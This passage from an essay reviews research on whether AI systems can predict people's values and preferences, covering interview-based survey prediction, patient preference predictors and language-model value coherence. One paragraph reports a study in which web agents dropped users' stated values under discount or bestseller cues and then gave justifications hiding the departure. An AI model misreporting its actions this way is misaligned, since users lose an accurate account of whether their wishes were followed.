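| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| *The same people two weeks later* | *79.5%* | *0.21* |

Always giving the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, so basic facts about people gave the model almost no information about them as individuals. Their interviews helped a good deal, and accuracy was still 67.1% with four fifths of each interview removed.

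The last row shows that people changed about one answer in five within two weeks, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. It also bears on determinacy. Some people will have misread a question or changed their minds, but on some questions they may have had no settled opinion for the model to find.

Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interviews, but the interviews still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave the model some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, the model could infer from someone being a full-time student that they probably had no supervisor at work. This is a modest extrapolation from one part of a person's present life to another.

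In the games, however, knowing what people said about themselves did not reduce the error, and no version of the simulation did better than guessing the average choice for everyone. The correlation between simulated and actual choices was 0.56 when the model had only basic facts about people, and between 0.45 and 0.50 when it had two-hour interviews or surveys. People's own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.90, so they were not playing at random and there was a stable pattern to predict.

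The result may be partly due to the model, whose simulated players stayed too close to whatever earned them the most money. Park and colleagues also suggest that interviews capture how people see themselves but not how they act on that view when money or reputation is at stake. Either way, the result counts against relying on words alone. An assistant that had interviewed Ana for two hours could probably predict what she would tell a survey about family and work, but the interview might not help it predict whether she would stay late for double pay.

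The study does not show that conduct would have done better, because the model had no record of how each person had played before. Stanley and colleagues, who inferred concern for others from repeated choices between small numbers of points, suggest such a record would have helped.

However, past choices are only useful to a system that can learn from them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two patients a person would give a kidney to. Showing the models 20 of that person's earlier decisions made little or no difference. Small neural networks trained on the same 20 decisions predicted about 82% of the person's choices when one patient had to be chosen. The decisions therefore contained enough information, but the language models failed to use it. As in the firefighting simulation, though, the test cases had the same structure as the examples.

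### Patients who can no longer answer

Predicting a patient's values matters when she is unconscious and doctors have to decide whether to keep treating her. Usually a relative has to say what she would have wanted, and relatives are often wrong. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model on material the patient had produced, such as her writing, to predict her choice. Earlier proposals relied on what people of similar age and background wanted, and critics objected that this ignored the patient's own reasons.

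Two years later nobody had formally tested the full proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say that they have not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype. They also explain why such a predictor is so hard to validate. The patient may have left no record of her wishes, and she can't be asked. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, nobody can check with her afterwards. If she recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before she fell ill.

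*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and co-workers, is the closest thing to a test. It used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing, but none of their own writing. The models predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and even a model given only demographic data did better than the participants' partners. Starke had earlier been among the critics who doubted that language models could predict patients' preferences.

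The partners did worse than models given a few facts, even though partners have usually had years of conversation and conduct to learn from. Perhaps most couples never discuss resuscitation, and nothing in ordinary life reveals what someone thinks about it. But the models could also learn from other people's answers to the same question, which the partners did not have.

Other researchers have tried predicting treatment choices from earlier ones. Reed and Ozdemir's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* describes an experiment with 50 artificial patients, based on the real choices of people in a study of cancer care. Each patient answered 48 questions about pairs of treatments that differed in expected survival, long-term survival, effects on health and cost. Cheng reports similar work in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, where GPT-4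 predicted choices correctly about 70% of the time. Its accuracy was 53% with five sample choices and 64% with ten, and further samples added little. Examples helped a language model here, unlike in the kidney study, but the new questions again closely resembled the old ones.

The project page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from the National University of Singapore's medical school, reports 86.7% agreement between an early prototype and its users. The prototype learns by discussing structured scenarios with people who can still answer. The page gives no sample size, and agreement is weak evidence if users saw the prototype's suggestion before they decided, because participants in the choice blindness experiments readily accepted answers that were not theirs.

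Earp and colleagues also cite an interview study in which a language model predicted attitudes with about 85% accuracy. This looks like an early result by Park and colleagues. If so, the 85% is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. In the revised paper, the model that had the interviews got 69.4% of survey answers right, while people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, which gives a ratio of 87%. A family that expected a predictor to be right 85% of the time would be trusting it too much.

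*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents a dilemma for predictors of patients' preferences. If a patient's record already says what she wants, doctors can read it and need no predictor. If it doesn't, the predictor has no evidence of her wishes. But a record can imply an answer without stating it, just as de Font-Reaulx's formula derives the value of a vaccine from someone's wish to avoid the flu. A woman who wrote for years that she dreaded depending on others, and who knew what a ventilator involves, has left evidence about whether she would want one, even if she never mentioned ventilators. The dilemma is more serious when the evidence in her writing conflicts, because a predictor will then choose between her possible wishes on grounds that may not be hers.

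All the tests so far predict what people say, or choose on paper, about an imagined illness. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. For those patients, even a perfect prediction of what they said when well could be a poor guide to what they want now. None of these studies includes evidence from the unconscious patient's actual situation, just as Ana's record doesn't cover the two years abroad.

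### Language models as listeners and speakers

If language is so useful for learning values, an AI that understands it has an advantage. LaCroix doubted that language models understand language. In 2024 he wrote that there is a real sense in which ChatGPT's output is "literally meaningless", because a model learns which words tend to follow others, and human readers supply the meaning. He added that if mastering language is as hard as building human-level AI, value alignment is impossible for sufficiently complex systems. That doesn't follow, because a problem that hard could still be solvable.

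LaCroix allows that a merely functional grasp of language could be enough to solve some alignment problems. By that standard, his pessimism is out of date. Language models now conduct two-hour interviews, ask users about preferences the users had overlooked, and draw conclusions about people's lives that nobody stated. Someone who follows Millidge would expect this of a system that has learned to predict human language. The models may still understand nothing in a deeper sense, but Ana's assistant can learn about her from her answers either way. LaCroix says that a language model that improved alignment would be further evidence for his view, and he is right that his argument gives no reason to expect otherwise.

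An assistant may understand a value but fail to act on it. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents 14 everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or finding a restaurant, on copies of real websites. Some instructions included an abstract value, such as frugality or concern for everyone's welfare, others included a concrete preference, such as "choose vegan options", and the rest included neither.

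The difference matters when an agent has to extrapolate to new choices. An agent instructed to choose vegan food knows what to order but not which car to rent. An agent instructed to care about everyone's welfare can apply that to both choices, but has to work out what it requires. Both kinds of instruction steered the agents towards matching choices and led them to use the sites' search filters more. Without guidance, the agents took the quickest route and tended to favour cheap or popular options, so an agent that knows nothing about Ana's values will not be neutral about them.

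Discount labels and bestseller badges often overrode the instructions, and the agents then gave justifications that hid their departure from the value. A user who read only the explanation might believe that the agent had followed her wishes. A general word such as "frugality" does not spell out what to do in these tasks, so they did test whether the agents could apply a value to new cases. But the personas were invented, and no actual frugal person judged the agents' purchases.

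Language models can talk about their own preferences, so they can be used to test whether fluent talk about values is enough for having determinate ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements about possible outcomes, ranging from least to most desirable. They had models choose repeatedly between each version and 30 other statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. GPT-5.4 kept to this order across all seven versions in only 41.3% of comparisons, or 58.6% when it could reason before answering. A smaller model in the same family did so in 74.3%. The test is strict, since a single dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure, and a model that fails might still have definite preferences that conflict. Even so, these models, which can discuss any value at length, often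 did not show the orderly ranking that monkeys trading juice showed without any words. This result is compatible with the constitutive claim, which makes language necessary for determinate values, not sufficient. But an agent's fluency about its values is poor evidence that it has a settled ranking.
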